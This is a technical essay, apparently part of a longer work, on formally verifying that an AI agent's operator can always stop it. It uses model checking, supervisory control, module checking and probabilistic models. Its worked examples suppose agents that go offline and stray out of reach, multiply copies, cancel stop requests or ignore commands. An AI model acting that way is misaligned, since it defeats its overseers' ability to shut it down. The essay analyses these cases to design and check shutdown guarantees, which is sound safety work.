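Checking AG EF off is harder than the halting problem. If a program halts, we can confirm that by running it for long enough. But suppose a system first picks any whole number, then runs a fixed program on that number, and is off once the program halts. AG EF off is then true exactly when the program halts on every number. No procedure can eventually confirm every true case of this kind, or every false one.

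The question is decidable for some restricted kinds of infinite model. One is a program with finitely many variable values and an unlimited stack of function calls. In 1997 Ahmed Bouajjani, Javier Esparza and Oded Maler showed that a finite automaton can represent the infinite set of states from which such a program can reach a given target, provided that an automaton can represent the target. A checker can therefore run the same search on automata instead of lists of states. The timed automata that UPPAAL is built on also have infinitely many states, because of their clocks, but a checker needs to consider only finitely many groups of clock values. AG EF off is therefore decidable for these automata, and UPPAAL's standard version rejects it because of its query language.

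Petri nets are another such class. A Petri net keeps a count of tokens in each of several places, and its steps remove tokens from some places and add them to others. It could model an agent that starts copies of itself, with one token for each running copy and no limit on their number. Here "off" would mean that no copies are running. A set of states is a home space if the net can reach it from every reachable state, which is exactly what AG EF requires of the "off" states.

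David de Frutos Escrig and Colette Johnen proved in 1989 that the home-space problem is decidable for certain target sets. In 2023 Petr Jančar and Jérôme Leroux extended this to every target that linear conditions on the token counts can describe, including "no copies are running". They showed how to compute a second set of states that the net can reach exactly when the home-space claim is false, so checking the claim becomes a search for a path to that set. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the worst-case running time grows as fast as the Ackermann function, which outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. The result also doesn't extend to all of CTL, since Esparza showed in the 1990s that no algorithm can decide every formula that combines EF with "and", "or" and "not" on Petri nets.

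## How can a controller be built that keeps the stop reachable?

When a model checker finds that AG EF off is false, an engineer can try to repair the system by preventing some of the steps that lead to states from which off can't be reached. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, gives a method for choosing which steps to prevent. It is typically applied to automated factories, where a bad move can leave a half-assembled product that no machine can finish.

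### Plants and supervisors

The theory starts with a plant, a transition system that describes everything the uncontrolled system can do. Each step has a name, called an event. A supervisor watches the events and decides after each one which to allow next. The events it can disable are called controllable, and the rest are called uncontrollable. The designer also marks some states, usually those in which the plant has completed a task.

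*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) uses a coffee machine as an example. Pressing the button is uncontrollable because the supervisor cannot prevent a customer from pressing it. Grinding, brewing and pouring are controllable, and the supervisor disables brewing until the machine has ground some beans. The marked state is the one in which the machine is ready for the next order.

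A supervisor has been compared to a parent, who can rule out options but cannot make things happen. If the supervisor allows several events, the plant takes one of them, and the model does not specify how it chooses. A filter that blocks some of a language-model agent's tool calls works the same way. A supervisor also cannot add steps, so if the plant has no stop button, no supervisor can provide one.

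### Nonblocking is AG EF off

A supervisor is nonblocking if, from every state the plant can reach under its control, some path of allowed steps leads to a marked state. If the designer marks exactly the intervention states, nonblocking is the property AG EF off, evaluated on the plant without the steps the supervisor disables. The path can be any length, although control engineers also have a time-bounded version of the property.

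Disabling steps can destroy this property as well as restore it. Ehlers and colleagues point out that if the only aim were to avoid bad behavior, there would be nothing to design, because the supervisor that disables every controllable event would work whenever any supervisor did. But it can leave the plant stuck. Suppose a supervisor in the console example could disable reconnection but not the loss of the connection. If it disabled everything it could, Unlinked would become a trap, even in the version without Stray.

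### The synthesis algorithm

The algorithm removes states from the model until only acceptable ones remain:

1. Delete every state that has no path to a marked state through the remaining states.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
3. Repeat both steps until neither deletes anything.

If the starting state has been deleted, no nonblocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor disables every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one and allows all other events.

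In the first round, step 1 is the backward search that a model checker uses for EF off. Step 2 is needed because a supervisor must intervene before the plant reaches a state from which an uncontrollable event can take it into a trap.

The algorithm has to repeat the deletion step because deleting one state can leave another with no path to a stop. Suppose the agent can enter a state called Updating, in which the operator cannot stop it, and the only way out is a reboot that leads to Unlinked. If the algorithm deletes Unlinked, Updating no longer has a path to a stop. The supervisor could disable the reboot, but then the agent would stay in Updating forever. So the algorithm deletes Updating in the next round, and the supervisor has to keep the agent from starting the update.

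### Three cases of the console example

In the variant with Stray, the result depends on whether the supervisor can disable the move from Unlinked to Stray and the loss of the connection. The system starts in Linked, and the supervisor can never disable the operator's stop or the reconnection.

| Can it disable the move to Stray? | Can it disable the loss of the connection? | Deleted states | Result |
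|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | Stray | disable the move |
| no | yes | Stray, Unlinked | disable the loss of the connection |
| no | no | Stray, Unlinked, Linked | no supervisor exists |

The supervisor might be able to disable the move if work can leave the machine only through a gateway that checks every transfer. If it can, the algorithm deletes the state Stray and finishes, because no uncontrollable event leads to Stray from another state. The agent can still work offline, and the operator can stop it once the connection comes back.

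If there is no such gateway, the supervisor may still be able to keep the agent online, but this is realistic only if the connection drops because the agent chooses to disconnect. After deleting Stray, the algorithm deletes Unlinked, because an uncontrollable move leads from Unlinked to Stray. Linked remains, so the supervisor forbids the agent to disconnect. The drawback is that the agent can no longer work offline, even when it would have reconnected without straying.

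If the connection is an ordinary network link, it can fail whatever the supervisor does, so the algorithm also deletes Linked. No supervisor can then keep the stop reachable, and the only safe choice is not to start the agent. If the system instead starts in Stopped and the supervisor can disable the restart, Stopped is the only state left, and the supervisor keeps the agent off permanently. To run the agent and keep the stop reachable, the designer would have to change the plant, for example by adding a stop that works in Stray.

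### Why the supervisor must not be able to disable the human stop

The operator's stop is "uncontrollable" in the sense that the supervisor cannot prevent it. The operator still decides whether and when to use it. If a designer made the stop controllable instead, the algorithm could satisfy AG EF off by disabling the operator's stop.

Suppose the machine also has a power switch that shuts it down permanently. Stopping the agent from the console starts an automatic recovery program, which may restart the work on a machine that the console does not reach. The algorithm deletes Stray, and then Stopped, because the supervisor cannot disable the recovery program. Linked remains because it still has a path to a stop through the power switch. If the console stop is controllable, the supervisor disables it because it leads to a deleted state. AG EF off is now true, but the operator's button no longer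 works. If the console stop is uncontrollable, the algorithm deletes Linked too and finds no supervisor. The designer then knows that part of the plant, in this case the recovery program, needs fixing.

A supervisor that remembers past events could also allow the stop only after every thousandth step of work. It would still be nonblocking, because every reachable state would have a path to Stopped, but pressing the stop button would usually have no effect.

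Modelling the stop as an uncontrollable event rules out both outcomes. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) defines a supervisor so that every set of events it allows must include all the uncontrollable ones. The supervisor therefore has to allow the stop wherever the plant does. This holds for the real machine only if the stop signal does not depend on the supervisor's approval, which an engineer has to check in the wiring and the software.

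The restart can safely be controllable. By refusing a restart, the supervisor can only keep the agent off.

### The least restrictive supervisor

More than one supervisor may keep the stop reachable. A supervisor that can disable both the loss of the connection and the move to Stray could prevent the agent from going offline, but disabling the move to Stray is enough. A nonblocking supervisor is least restrictive, or maximally permissive, if it allows every event that any other nonblocking supervisor would allow at the same point.

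Ehlers and colleagues prove that if the supervisor sees every event and a nonblocking supervisor exists, there is a unique least restrictive nonblocking supervisor. They also prove that it can decide what to allow from the current state alone.

Their proof combines supervisors, but the same idea is simpler in terms of states. A set of states is called sound here if no uncontrollable event leads out of it and every state in it can reach a stop without leaving the set. The states that a plant can reach under a nonblocking supervisor form a sound set. The union of two sound sets is also sound, because each state keeps the path it already had. The union of all sound sets is therefore the largest sound set. The algorithm ends with this set, and the least restrictive supervisor allows every step that stays inside it.

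Controllers cannot be combined in this way when the requirement is about what must eventually happen. Suppose a controller has to stop the agent again and again. One controller might allow ten steps of work between stops, another eleven, and so on without limit. A controller that allowed everything any of these allowed would never have to stop the agent. Ehlers and colleagues use a similar example to show that such requirements may have no least restrictive controller with finitely many states.

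### When the supervisor cannot see everything

The theorem about least restrictive supervisors can fail if the supervisor cannot see some events. Suppose the agent can transfer its work to another machine. If the agent is online, the console follows the work, so a transfer from Linked leads back to Linked. A transfer from Unlinked leads to Stray. The supervisor can forbid transfers and can forbid going offline, but it cannot see whether the agent is online.

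A supervisor that could observe everything would let the agent go offline and forbid transfers only while it was offline. A supervisor that cannot observe whether the agent is offline has to apply the same rule in both states. It can keep the stop reachable by forbidding either all transfers or going offline. If it allows both, the agent can go offline and then transfer its work to Stray. Each rule permits something that the other forbids, so neither is the least restrictive.

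Under partial observation, the supervisor therefore has to block some harmless behavior, and a least restrictive supervisor is no longer guaranteed to exist. One does exist if the supervisor can observe every event that it can disable, which in this example means observing when the agent goes offline.

An algorithm can decide whether a single supervisor that sees only some events can keep the stop reachable, but no algorithm can decide this in general for several supervisors that each see and control different events and cannot communicate.

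### The comparison with reactive synthesis

Computer scientists have their own approach to building controllers automatically, called reactive synthesis, which goes back to a problem Alonzo Church posed in 1957. The designer writes a formula about the controller's inputs and outputs, and an algorithm looks for a controller that satisfies it whatever inputs arrive. Researchers usually treat this as a game between the controller and its environment.

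The algorithm may find that no such controller exists. In one of Ehlers and colleagues' examples, a coffee machine must respond to every button press with two steps of grinding and then three steps of brewing without grinding. If a customer pressed the button in two successive steps, the machine would have to both grind and not grind in the third step.

In reactive synthesis, any controller that satisfies the formula is usually enough, while supervisory control requires the least restrictive one. A controller from reactive synthesis also initiates events, whereas a supervisor only forbids them.

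Many synthesis tools take linear-time (LTL) formulas, which cannot express nonblocking. An LTL formula that is true of a system stays true when a supervisor removes steps, even if the supervisor disables every route to a stop. Ehlers and colleagues therefore translate supervisory control into a reactive synthesis problem with a branching-time requirement.

Majumdar and Schmuck explain that a designer cannot avoid branching time just by adding assumptions about the plant, because the controller can "cheat" by making them false. For example, a designer could reuse the two fairness assumptions from Lamport's method, about the connection and the operator, and ask for a controller that guarantees infinitely many stops whenever both are true. If the controller can disable reconnection, it can wait for the connection to drop and then keep it down, which satisfies the requirement without any further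 stops.

Majumdar and Schmuck exclude such controllers by requiring that every finite run under the supervisor can still continue in a way that satisfies the assumptions. Lamport's machine closure condition serves the same purpose in his proofs of possibility. Majumdar and Schmuck state that their requirement is not a linear-time property either. They handle it with "obliging games", in which the controller must leave its environment able to satisfy the assumptions.

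### Turning the possible path into a move in a game

Linear-time methods can be useful for building supervisors. *Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis* (Hausmann, Jha and Piterman, 2023) showed that a game with a linear winning condition can solve the supervisor synthesis problem, contrary to a widespread belief.

The game has two positions for each state of the plant. In one, the environment either takes an uncontrollable event or hands the move to the controller. In the other, the controller either takes any event, including an uncontrollable one, or hands the move back. The controller wins if, infinitely often, the environment takes an uncontrollable event itself or the play passes through a marked state.

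If the environment lets the controller choose every step from some point on, the controller has to reach a stop again and again. It can't reach a stop from Stray, so it loses there. If the supervisor can't disable the move to Stray, the controller also loses from Unlinked, because the environment can make that move and then let the controller choose every step after that.

This is consistent with the result that LTL cannot express AG EF off. An LTL formula about the plant has to be true on every path, but in the game the controller can choose the path, and that choice replaces the E in EF.

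A winning controller keeps heading for a stop, which a designer doesn't want a supervisor to do. Hausmann and colleagues therefore build the supervisor from the set of positions where the controller can win, and allow every event that keeps the system within that set. In the console example, this lets the agent keep working for as long as the operator likes.

The game also gives a faster algorithm. The original method may need a new backward search after each deletion. With n states and e events, its worst-case running time therefore grows with n²e. Hausmann and colleagues reduce this to n² or ne, whichever is larger. For 10,000 states and 100 events, the bound falls from 10 billion to 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

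Their game is also much smaller than the one in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, 2020). That game has a separate position for every set of events the supervisor might allow, and with 20 controllable events there are over a million such sets.

### Further requirements and larger plants

Designers usually want more from a system than a reachable stop. Ehlers and colleagues show how to add a requirement that certain sequences of events never happen. The designer writes a small automaton that tracks the requirement, combines it with the plant, and marks a combined state only if both parts are marked. Once a run breaks the requirement, it can no longer reach a marked state, so the same algorithm deletes the states it enters from then on.

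The new requirement may conflict with keeping the stop reachable. Suppose an agent that has lost its connection can restore it only by running a repair program, which might erase a log that the agent must keep. If the supervisor allows the repair, it cannot prevent the loss of the log, but if it disables the repair, the operator can never stop the agent. If the supervisor also cannot prevent the connection from dropping, no supervisor can meet both requirements.

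Engineers can also build a separate supervisor for each requirement, but supervisors that are each nonblocking may block the plant when they run together. Suppose an agent must reconnect by cable or radio before it can be stopped. If one supervisor forbids the cable and another forbids the radio, each alone leaves a path to a stop, but together they leave none. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) notes that engineers can test for such conflicts and build an additional coordinator to resolve them.

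Goorden and colleagues also report that supervisory control had not been widely accepted in industry after 30 years of research, and that its algorithms often cannot handle large models. When they tried several methods on models of real infrastructure, an unsuitable method could run out of memory.

Some of these models, however, needed no synthesis, because the engineers' own requirements already kept the marked states reachable. Goorden and colleagues give conditions for recognizing such models without listing all their states. Each requirement must allow an action only under certain conditions on other components, and the resulting dependencies between components must not form a cycle. If they do, engineers need to synthesize supervisors only for the components in the cycles.

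Another way to handle many states is to describe them with formulas, as symbolic model checkers do. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that works backwards from forbidden states and adds conditions to the controllable steps that lead towards them. In the paper's example, an uncontrollable event can lead to a forbidden state only when y equals 2 and x is greater than 2. The algorithm therefore restricts earlier controllable steps so that the variables never have those values when the event can occur.

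Their algorithm handles forbidden states but not nonblocking. A designer who already knew the trap could use the algorithm to keep the system out of it, but the added conditions might remove the last path to a stop from another state, so she would have to check AG EF off again on the restricted system.

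## Whose steps does the formula count, and is a possibility worth proving?

Supervisory control distinguishes steps that a supervisor can disable from those it cannot. The formula AG EF off makes no such distinction. EF off is true if any path leads to a stop, whether the steps on that path belong to the operator, the network or the AI system. The formula can therefore hold merely because the agent might cooperate or something lucky might happen.

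### Paths that need the agent's help

Suppose that in the console example without Stray, the agent's own software manages the connection. Once the connection drops, it comes back only if the agent chooses to reconnect, and the operator can only wait.

The model has the same states, steps and labels as before. The value of a CTL formula depends only on these, so AG EF off is still true. But the path from Unlinked to Stopped now requires the agent to put itself back within the operator's reach, and the proof doesn't rule out an agent that never does so.

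Luck can make the formula true in the same way. Lamport points out that he could withdraw money from a cash machine without having an account if a medium-sized meteorite hit the machine. In the variant with Stray, if a modeller added a step in which the stray machine happens to connect itself to the console, AG EF off would change from false to true, however unlikely that step was.

### What changes when the agent's policy is fixed

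A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. Until a designer builds a particular policy into the model, each action the agent might take is a separate step. After that, only the steps the agent would take remain.

In the version where only the agent can reconnect, `AG EF off` stays true if the agent's policy is to reconnect at once. A policy of staying offline deletes the step from Unlinked to Linked, so the agent can never leave Unlinked and the formula becomes false. The original proof was compatible with both policies. Fixing the policy can also make a false formula true. In the variant with Stray, a policy of never moving the work does this by deleting the step into Stray. A result about the open model, whether true or false, is therefore not guaranteed to hold once the policy is fixed, and the designer has to run the check again with the policy included.

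The branches that remain must belong to people or to the environment. If the designer fixed the behavior of both, every state would have exactly one next step, and the system could follow only one path. A and E would then mean the same thing, and AG EF off would mean only that the system is off infinitely often. For people to be "still able" to intervene, the model has to leave at least one choice open, and that choice should be a person's.

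Fixing the policy of a real agent is harder than it sounds. If the agent reconnects only after ten failed attempts, the states have to include a counter. A language model usually samples its output from a distribution that gives almost every text some probability, however small. If the designer keeps a branch for every output with nonzero probability, nearly all the agent's branches survive, and EF off may be true only because of an output that nobody will ever see. A proof also covers only the policy in the model, so the developer needs a new one after retraining the agent.

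A designer who doesn't want to depend on the agent's policy can leave the agent's behavior open and require that the stop remain possible after anything the agent does, and that reaching it not depend on the agent's help. Plain CTL can't express this requirement, because its quantifiers A and E apply to everyone's steps at once.

### An operator who never presses stop

The operator's choices cause the opposite problem. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include human behavior. They doubt that a model of a person could be both interpretable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself be a general AI system. They suggest nondeterminism instead, where the world model gives a set of possible behaviors for each person and the verifier checks the safety specification for every combination of those behaviors.

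This suits a requirement such as "the agent never erases the log", which should hold whatever people do, but it doesn't suit AG EF off. An operator might never press stop. Holding that behavior fixed removes the step from Linked to Stopped, so the system never stops and the formula is false. Every design fails this test, even one with a perfect stop button. The designer could remove such operators from the set, but then the proof would assume that every operator presses stop sooner or later.

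The conflict is between "for every human behavior" in the verifier's task and "for some path" in the formula. *Module Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1996) describes the same conflict using two drinks machines. Both boil water, but the first then chooses between tea and coffee itself, while the second lets the customer choose. They have the same transition system, so an ordinary model checker reports that AG EF tea is true of both. Kupferman and Vardi consider this wrong for the second machine, because it will never serve tea if every customer chooses coffee.

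Kupferman and Vardi proposed a stricter test called module checking. It divides the states into those where the system chooses the next step and those where its environment does. The formula must be true however the environment restricts its own choices, provided it keeps at least one in each state. For formulas that use only A, the stricter test makes no difference, because restricting choices only removes paths. For CTL in general, it is much harder than ordinary model checking, and its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. But Kupferman and Vardi showed that AG EF formulas still take only linear time, and *Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) reports that existing tools need at most an easy adjustment to handle them.

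The backward search changes only slightly. A state where the system chooses joins the set if at least one of its steps leads into the set, while a state where the environment chooses joins only if all of its steps do.

For shutdown, it makes more sense to treat the agent as the environment and the people as the system. The test then checks whether a stop remains possible no matter which of its own steps the agent refuses to take, which amounts to checking AG EF off for every policy at once. If only the agent can reconnect, the test fails at Unlinked. To run the test, the modeller has to split a state like Linked, where both the agent and the operator can act, into one state for the agent's turn and one for the operator's.

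If people do have to count as the environment, the designer can add an assumption about them. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited* (1997), discuss a machine that sells ham and cheese sandwiches. It can always eventually serve ham if its customers leave both choices open, but not if nobody in the queue likes ham. A designer might know that the machine stands in a vegetarian village. Their extended method checks a requirement only for environments that satisfy a stated assumption. For the console, the assumption could be that whenever the connection is up, pressing stop is among the operator's possible next steps. This holds even if she never finds a reason to press it, because the assumption is only about what she could do.

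### Naming who acts

Dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt introduced in 1976, can state whose steps lead to the stop. Its formulas contain names for actions. [a]φ means that φ is true after every way of performing a, and ⟨a⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one way of performing it. A star means "repeated any finite number of times, including zero". The formula

[agent*]⟨operator⟩off

therefore means that however many steps the agent takes, the operator then has a step that leads directly to a stop.

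The formula is too easy to satisfy as it stands. When only the network can break the connection, the agent's steps alone never lead out of Linked, so the formula is true at Linked even though the connection might drop. The square brackets should cover the steps of everyone who could cause trouble. If "any" stands for a step by anyone, AG EF off is the same as [any*]⟨any*⟩off, and the designer can strengthen it by limiting whose steps count inside ⟨ ⟩.

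| Formula | Network can restore the link | Only the agent can restore the link | Only the agent can restore the link, but the operator can cut the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| [any*]⟨any*⟩off | true | true | true |
| [any*]⟨(operator or network)*⟩off | true | false | true |
| [any*]⟨operator*⟩off | false | false | true |

The middle formula can hold when the operator needs the network to work, but not when the operator needs the agent to cooperate. The last formula holds only if the operator can stop the agent without relying on either, so it fails whenever the link can drop, unless the operator can stop the agent without the link.

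In dynamic logic, ⟨operator*⟩off can be true even if the agent can prevent every stop. Suppose the operator has to request a stop and then confirm it, and the agent can cancel the request before she confirms it. The formula is still true, because on some path she takes both steps in a row, but a fast agent could cancel every request. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduces a logical operator that names a group of players, so a formula can require the human to have a strategy that leads to a stop whatever everyone else does. The paper calls this "adversarial possibility", in contrast to the "collaborative possibility" that EF expresses, where a stop may depend on everyone's cooperation.

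### Giving the steps probabilities

Lamport sees almost no practical use in knowing that something might happen without knowing how probable it is. The only way he knows to find that probability is to assign probabilities to the steps of a transition system and analyze the result mathematically, for example as a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, each step has a positive probability that depends only on the current state, and the probabilities of the steps out of any state add up to one.

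In a finite Markov chain, AG EF off is true at the start exactly when the system is off infinitely often with probability one.

One half of the proof assumes that AG EF off is false. Some finite path then leads from the start into a trap. The probability of that path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it is greater than zero. Once in the trap, the system is never off again, so the probability of being off infinitely often is less than one.

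For the other half, suppose AG EF off is true. Let n be the number of states and p the smallest probability of any step.

1. From any reachable state, the shortest path to an off state visits no state twice. It therefore has at most n − 1 steps, and its probability is at least q = pⁿ⁻¹.
2. Divide the run into blocks of n states. Whatever state a block starts in, it contains an off state with probability at least q.
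3. The probability that k blocks in a row contain no off state is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.
4. So from any given moment, the probability that the system is never off again is zero. There are only countably many moments, so the probability that this happens at any of them is also zero, and the system is off infinitely often with probability one.

Lamport's method for proving possibility properties relies on fairness assumptions where this proof relies on probabilities.

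The theorem depends only on which steps exist, not on how probable they are. Suppose that at each step from Linked, the connection drops with probability 0.01 and the operator stops the agent with probability 0.01. From Unlinked, the connection comes back with probability 0.1. Starting from Linked, the average wait for a stop is 110 steps. If the operator's probability of pressing stop falls to one in a billion, the average wait rises to 1.1 billion steps, but AG EF off is still true.

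A trap makes the formula false even if the agent is unlikely to reach it before the first stop. Suppose that Unlinked also leads to Stray with probability 0.001, and the other probabilities have their original values. In about 99% of runs, the operator stops the agent before it can stray. But if she keeps restarting it, the agent eventually ends up in Stray with probability one.

The theorem also requires the chain to be finite. For example, an agent might start with one running copy. At each step, the number of copies rises by one with probability 2/3 or falls by one, because someone shuts a copy down, with probability 1/3. If "off" means that no copies are running, a path to off exists from every state. But the number of copies tends to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches zero is only 1/2.

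In a finite chain, AG EF off amounts to a prediction that the operator will stop the agent again and again. A designer who wants to leave her free to stop it isn't making that prediction. It follows from assuming that she presses stop with a fixed probability at every step. A real operator acts for reasons and may never have a reason to stop the agent. If her probability of pressing is zero, the chain has no step to Stopped and the formula is false, even if the button works and she could press it at any time.

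A Markov decision process comes closer to modelling a free choice, because it assigns probabilities to the agent and the network but leaves the operator's choices open. If the process is finite, AG EF off is true exactly when, from every reachable state, the operator has some way of acting that leads to a stop with probability one. Choosing at random among all her options is one such way, because it produces a Markov chain with the same steps, to which the theorem applies. The formula therefore establishes that she could bring about a stop, but doesn't predict whether she will. The designer still has to know the agent's policy well enough to tell which of its steps have a probability above zero.

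### Lamport's objection

Lamport also objects more generally that "one never wants to assert possibility properties as correctness properties of a system". He thinks people who disagree often rely on an ambiguity in everyday language. They may say that it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money from a cash machine, but the customer needs a guarantee that she will receive the money if she presses the right buttons.

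Lamport makes the same point about a keyboard in his 1998 paper. He says it is enough to prove that the letter q never appears on the screen unless someone types it, and that it eventually appears if someone does. The first is a safety property and the second is a liveness property, and knowing that a q might appear adds nothing to them.

Lamport also attributes the popularity of possibility properties to formalisms that can express safety but not liveness. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so people who use these formalisms need another way to rule it out. They cannot say that the system must do something, but they can at least show that it might.

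He makes an exception for checking that a model is sensible. He saw this use after learning that Bob Kurshan, whom he describes as very reasonable, regularly verified such properties. If customers can press a button on the real machine but can't in the model, the model is wrong. On this view, proving AG EF off would check that the modeller had included the stop button.

One good reply is that with shutdown, people want the option itself. A customer at a cash machine wants money, so the possibility of getting some is a poor substitute. An operator usually hopes never to stop the agent, but she wants to remain able to. The conditional "if she presses stop, the agent stops" doesn't guarantee that she can stop it, because the conditional is still true if someone removes the button.

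Lamport's examples make this easy to miss because the cash machine has no influence over whether the customer presses its buttons. His paper recommends checking that a model allows the events that the system cannot prevent. With an AI agent, we may not know whether the system can prevent the operator from pressing stop. A model that assumes she can reach the button assumes part of what the designer wanted to prove.

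The other reply is that control engineers treat nonblocking as a requirement on the finished system, and redesign the plant if no supervisor can achieve it. Lamport could answer that a factory owner wants finished products, and that engineers settle for "can finish" only because a supervisor can't make events happen. That may well be true of factories, but it doesn't apply to an emergency stop, which the owner would rather not use.

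Lamport's objection is stronger when AG EF off is the only guarantee. An operator who presses stop wants the agent to stop, but AG EF off holds even if the agent may ignore her, as long as it might also obey.

### A rival specification in two parts

A designer who accepts Lamport's argument can replace AG EF off with two claims:

- The stop command is always enabled: AG ready.
- Every stop command is followed by a stop: AG (asked → AF off).

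Here "ready" labels the states in which the system would accept a stop command, and "asked" labels those in which the operator has just given one. Lamport classifies "always enabled" as a safety property, and the other claim is a liveness property, so a linear-time tool can check both once the states are labeled.

The specification depends on the label "ready" being accurate. If someone disconnects the button but the model still labels every state "ready", both claims are true, because nobody can give a command for the agent to disobey. The designer can prevent this by computing the label from the model's steps, so that a state is "ready" only if the operator has a step from it to a state labeled "asked". The two claims then imply AG EF off, since the operator could give the command from any reachable state and every path after the command would lead to a stop.

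This version also fits the verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Once the designer has computed "ready" while leaving the operator's choices open, the label describes what the machine would accept and doesn't depend on what the operator does. Both claims can then be true for every human behavior, including never pressing stop. This matters because Dalrymple and colleagues list AI hardware with a remote-operated kill switch among the things developers could prove in the near term without a complex specification.

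The two specifications detect different faults.

| Design | AG EF off | Command always enabled | Every command followed by a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link can drop and come back | true | false | true |
| The link can drop and the agent can stray | false | false | true |
| The link never drops, but the agent may ignore commands | true | true | false |
| A power switch works in every state | true | true | true |

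AG EF off does not distinguish the agent that may ignore commands from the power switch that always works, although a designer would very much want to. The two-part specification distinguishes these two, but it does not distinguish a link that can come back from an agent that can stray beyond recovery.

The definition of a command can determine which of the two claims fails. Suppose the console accepts commands while the link is down and delivers them when the link returns. The command is then always enabled, but a stop may never follow, because the link might stay down forever. The designer could assume that the link always comes back, which may be reasonable for an ordinary network fault. But if only the agent can reconnect, that assumption is about the agent's behavior.

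"Always enabled" is too strong a requirement for a console that sometimes loses its connection. The designer can weaken it to AG EF ready, which means that the command never becomes permanently unavailable, and keep the claim that every command is followed by a stop. Together, these still imply AG EF off and rule out an agent that may ignore commands. But AG EF ready contains an E, so she still has to specify whose steps may make the command available again.

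## Does a proof about the model hold for the real system?

A model can lack a step that the real system can take, or contain a step that the system can't take. Either error can undermine a proof of AG EF off, but only a missing step can undermine a proof that something never happens.

A step missing from the model matters because the formula covers every state the system can reach. If the modeller doesn't know that work can move to another machine, the model has no Stray state and satisfies the formula, while the real system has a trap. The formula also requires that a path to a stop exist, so an extra step in the model matters too. If the model includes a stop button that nobody wired up, the real system lacks the path through it.

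### Over-approximation

An over-approximation is a simplified model that allows every step the real system allows, and possibly more. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. The modeller merges groups of states and adds a step from one group to another whenever some state in the first has a step to some state in the second. Every run of the real system then has a counterpart in the model, so anything true of all runs of the model is true of all runs of the real system.

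Claims that some path exists have no such guarantee. Piribauer and Zschuppe give the example of a counter that goes up or down by one at each step. The claim that some sequence of three steps ends at 0 is true of a coarse model of the counter and false of a finer one. If the counter starts at 0, for instance, three steps always leave it at an odd number. But if a modeller merges all the other numbers into a single state, "not 0", the model can leave 0, stay at "not 0" for a step and then return to 0.

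Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that, where feasible, conservatively over-approximate every future effect relevant to the specification. This suits their leading example, a "never" claim about harming humans. Such a model may include harms that could never happen, so a proof may fail even when the real system is safe, but a proof that succeeds also holds for the real system. A proof of AG EF off (from every reachable state, some path leads to shutdown) can succeed on the model even if the property fails in the real system, because the only path to shutdown may depend on a step that exists only in the model.

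They also suggest allowing for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a policy provably satisfies an n-step specification in the model, it satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 90%. This bound works for specifications about what happens during the run. But AG EF off also depends on steps that the system could take but doesn't, so a model could predict a whole run correctly and still be wrong about whether anyone could have stopped it.

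Monitoring the real system can reveal a step missing from the model when the system does something the model doesn't allow. Operating logs don't show which untaken steps were possible, so monitoring can't reveal a step that exists only in the model. Somebody has to try the stop from a given state to find out whether it works there.

### Merging Unlinked and Stray

In the console example with Stray, the operator can't distinguish Unlinked from Stray because her console shows no connection to the agent in either state. A modeller might therefore merge them into one state, Disconnected.

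| Step in the merged model | Real steps behind it | Can every real state it stands for take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to Linked | the same | yes |
| Linked to Disconnected | Linked to Unlinked | yes |
| Linked to Stopped | the same | yes |
| Disconnected to Disconnected | Unlinked to Unlinked, Unlinked to Stray, Stray to Stray | yes |
| Disconnected to Linked | Unlinked to Linked | no, Stray can't |
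| Stopped to Stopped | the same | yes |
| Stopped to Linked | the same | yes |

Apart from the name of one state, the merged model has the same states and steps as the version without Stray. AG EF off is therefore true of the merged model, although it is false of the original. The mistake comes from the step from Disconnected to Linked, which the merged model allows for both Unlinked and Stray, although only Unlinked has it in the original.

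### Must-steps

The last column of the table gives the repair. Each state in a simplified model stands for a set of real states. A must-step from that state is one that every real state in the set can take. Any other step is one that some of them can take, but perhaps not all.

To prove AG EF off, the checker searches backwards from the off states through must-steps only, and forwards from the start through all steps. In the merged model, the backward search reaches Stopped and Linked but not Disconnected, because the step from Disconnected to Linked isn't a must-step. The forward search reaches Disconnected, so the proof correctly fails.

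When the proof succeeds, the result also holds for the real system. The forward search covers every state the real system can reach, because the merged model includes every step the real system can take. From each of those states, the real system can match the first must-step on the path to a stop, which takes it to a state where it can match the next, and so on until it is off.

A failed proof doesn't mean that the formula is false, so the checker needs three possible answers:

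- AG EF off is true if every state that the forward search finds has a path of must-steps to a stop.
- It is false if must-steps lead from the start to a state with no path to a stop, even counting the steps that aren't must-steps.
- Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

The merged model gives "unknown". If the modeller splits Disconnected back into its two parts, every step becomes a must-step and the answer becomes "false".

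The same idea works for other CTL formulas. According to *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), AX φ is true if every possible step leads to a state where φ is true, false if some must-step leads to a state where φ is false, and unknown otherwise. *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) traces the approach to work by Bruns and Godefroid starting in 1999, and to a 2001 paper by Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan that used it to refine simplified models. The approach doesn't need a new kind of checker, because a program can run an ordinary one twice and combine the results.

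### More detail can prove less

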